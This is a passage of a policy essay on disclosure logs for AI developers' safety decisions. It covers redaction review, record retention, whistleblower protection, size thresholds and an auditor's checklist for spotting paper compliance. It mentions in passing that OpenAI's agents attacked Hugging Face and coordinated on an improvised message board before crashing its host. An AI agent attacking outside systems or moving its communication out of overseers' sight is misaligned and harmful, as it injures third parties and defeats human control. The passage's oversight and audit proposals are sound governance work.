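Suppose that on March 1, 2027, an executive goes against the safety group's written advice and lets staff use a new model to write training code. The regulator hears the same day. The public entry is due by May 30, but if the company releases the model on April 12, the entry is due that day. Competitors may learn from the entry that the model existed earlier than they thought, and some may speed up their own work. A three-month delay reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

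If publication would expose a weakness that the company has not yet fixed, the regulator could extend the deadline by 90 days at a time and publish the number of extensions it has granted. Without these conditions, the company could delay publication indefinitely by saying that the weakness was still not fixed.

### Who rules on redactions

According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York will copy California's rule on redactions, so developers in both states will make their own redactions. It makes sense for the company to propose them, since it knows best what is sensitive. But if nobody else routinely reads the full text, the company can remove embarrassing facts along with dangerous ones.

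The METR and Redwood pilot shows how much information readers can lose this way. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the two groups agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact. They could not independently disclose those redactions, The Straits Times reports. Transluce's later agreement is better because it lets Transluce take a dispute to the SSC. If the dispute were over a log of decisions, though, the SSC would sometimes be deciding whether to keep its own record secret.

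An independent reviewer at the regulator should decide within 14 days whether a redaction is justified, and the company should have to show what harm publication would do. The redacted entry can go online in the meantime. The company should not be able to redact the date, the type of action, the decision-maker or the vote unless the work is classified.

The reviewer may be too cautious, because officials get blamed for leaks but rarely for unnecessary secrecy. Assessors should therefore keep the right to tell the public that a redaction affected their conclusions, even if the reviewer approved the redaction.

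### How long to keep the records

California and New York require developers to keep unredacted text for five years, which can be too short. If a company publishes an entry in June 2027 and withdraws the model in 2031, it can destroy the full text in June 2032, perhaps before a lawsuit over the model's last months has reached the evidence stage. The earlier version of the RAISE Act required audit reports to be kept for the life of the model plus five years, which is a better period. Under that rule, the company in this example would have to keep the full text until 2036.

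The rule should cover technical records as well as committee papers. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board. Not For Private Gain reports that when the agents crashed the service that hosted it, OpenAI rebuilt the service and wiped the board as a side effect. Because repairs can destroy evidence unintentionally, a report of a possible loss of control should automatically require the developer to copy the affected systems before anyone repairs them, unless copying would prolong an attack.

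Companies will object that keeping every message is expensive and gives hackers more to steal. Companies could instead keep only the decision-makers' messages about the model from the 30 days before each logged decision, which would preserve most of what an investigator needs.

### Protecting people who report breaches

Outsiders can't tell when an entry is false, so the rule depends heavily on insiders to report it. New York's final law leaves out whistleblower protections, according to MultiState, and California's law protects only some employees.

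OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety, thezvi reports. OpenAI may have been justified, but a colleague who knows of a missing log entry might still hesitate to tell an assessor. The assessors' terms add to the problem, because if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio.

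A disclosure rule should protect current and former committee members, employees and contractors who tell the regulator or an assessor that an entry is missing or false. They should be able to do this without the company finding out and without having to show that the decision endangered anyone. The rule should also override confidentiality agreements that would prevent these reports.

Legal protection for staff who report problems works less well in a small group. If only three people attended a meeting, the company can guess who talked, and proving retaliation may take years. Scheduled reporting would help a little. For example, if the regulator asked every panel member twice a year whether the log was accurate, answering would not single anyone out.

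### The burden on smaller developers

OpenAI's spokesman told CBS News that California's lawsuit "appears to single out" the company over a problem found at every major AI lab (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). A general law would answer that complaint, but it needs a threshold, or a ten-person startup will have to keep the same records as OpenAI.

The work is modest for a large developer. If each of the 40 entries takes three hours, the log takes 120 hours a year, or three weeks of one person's time. Assessments and redaction disputes would take more time.

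The RAISE Act applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. That figure replaced a threshold based on the cost of computing, according to The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The change protects small businesses, but it also leaves out a company that has raised billions from investors and trained a very capable model but sold almost nothing. The amount of computing used in training is a better threshold for requiring a log of decisions, because a model's capabilities don't depend on its owner's sales. A company above that threshold but with little revenue could keep a shorter log covering internal use, releases and overrides. It would still have to hire or train someone to keep the log, but a rule that exempted it would miss some of the riskiest decisions.

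### Decisions that move into conversation

Executives can settle a question over dinner and have a panel approve it the next morning. The log will correctly record the panel's vote and reason but omit the dinner conversation.

A company can at least make it difficult to act without a log entry. Its computing system could block a large training run, or staff access to a new model, until somebody enters a log number. An executive who wanted to avoid the log would then need an engineer to bypass the control, which would leave a record and a witness.

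Overrides are the weak point, because they depend on somebody having objected in writing. If a manager talks a researcher out of her concern during a walk, there is no override to disclose. Access to internal messages would help an assessor notice that a concern was suddenly dropped, but OpenAI's current assessors don't have it, and no rule can cover a conversation that nobody wrote down. Requiring safety staff to send their first recommendation to the log before discussing it with executives would catch some of these cases, but it would also make some researchers hold back until they were certain.

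David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, has argued that AI companies need to look beyond specific rules and new laws to their culture. He wants them to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. A log could show a regulator that a company keeps overriding its safety staff, though he is right that it won't make anyone careful.

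### An auditor's checklist

The most natural way to check a log, picking some entries and asking for the papers behind them, can miss decisions that were never logged. If the company with 40 decisions leaves out the six that its executive made alone, an auditor could examine all 34 remaining entries and find nothing wrong.

She should instead use the company's systems to list every large training run, grant of access and release, then look for the matching entries. If all 40 decisions appear in those systems and she picks 10 at random, she has about an 85% chance of finding at least one of the six missing entries. With 15, the chance is about 95%. Forty is few enough to check in full, but sampling would be worthwhile at a company with hundreds of decisions.

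She also needs to know how much she is taking on trust. Not For Private Gain reviewed the 20 commitments OpenAI made when it restructured and could mark eight only as "presumed compliant". These include the attorney general's regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders, about which nothing is public. An auditor with access should be able to check whether OpenAI is keeping such commitments.

| Sign of paper compliance | Document that would expose it | What to look for |
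|---|---|---|
| The register has not changed since a reorganisation | Board consents and letters delegating powers | A person or panel with powers that the register does not list |
| The log has fewer entries than the company has new models | Computing and access records | Training or internal use with no entry |
| Entries appear in batches at the end of a quarter | The log's edit history | Entries written after the company acted |
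| Every vote is unanimous | Safety staff's first recommendation, and comments on it | Objections that disappeared before the vote |
| Reasons refer to a "holistic" judgment | The test plan, with its original date | A standard that the company set or changed after seeing the results |
| The committee approves long reports in short meetings | Calendar entries and the emails that sent out the papers | Members who received the report an hour before voting |
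| The log shows no overrides | Launch checklists and lists of open safety tasks | Recommended safeguards that nobody had built by the release date |
| The log shows no decisions to keep a model running after a warning | Incident tickets and staff's anonymous reports | Warnings that staff closed without telling the committee |
| Most redactions cite trade secrets | The unredacted entries | Votes, dates or criticism under the black ink |
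| An outside assessor found no problems | The assessor's contract and its list of refused requests | Committee decisions outside the scope of the assessment |

The auditor should also ask for every version of the company's internal policies that was in force during the year, because the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own. She should collect the computing and access records first, before the company knows which decisions she will examine, because a committee paper is much easier to rewrite than months of system logs.
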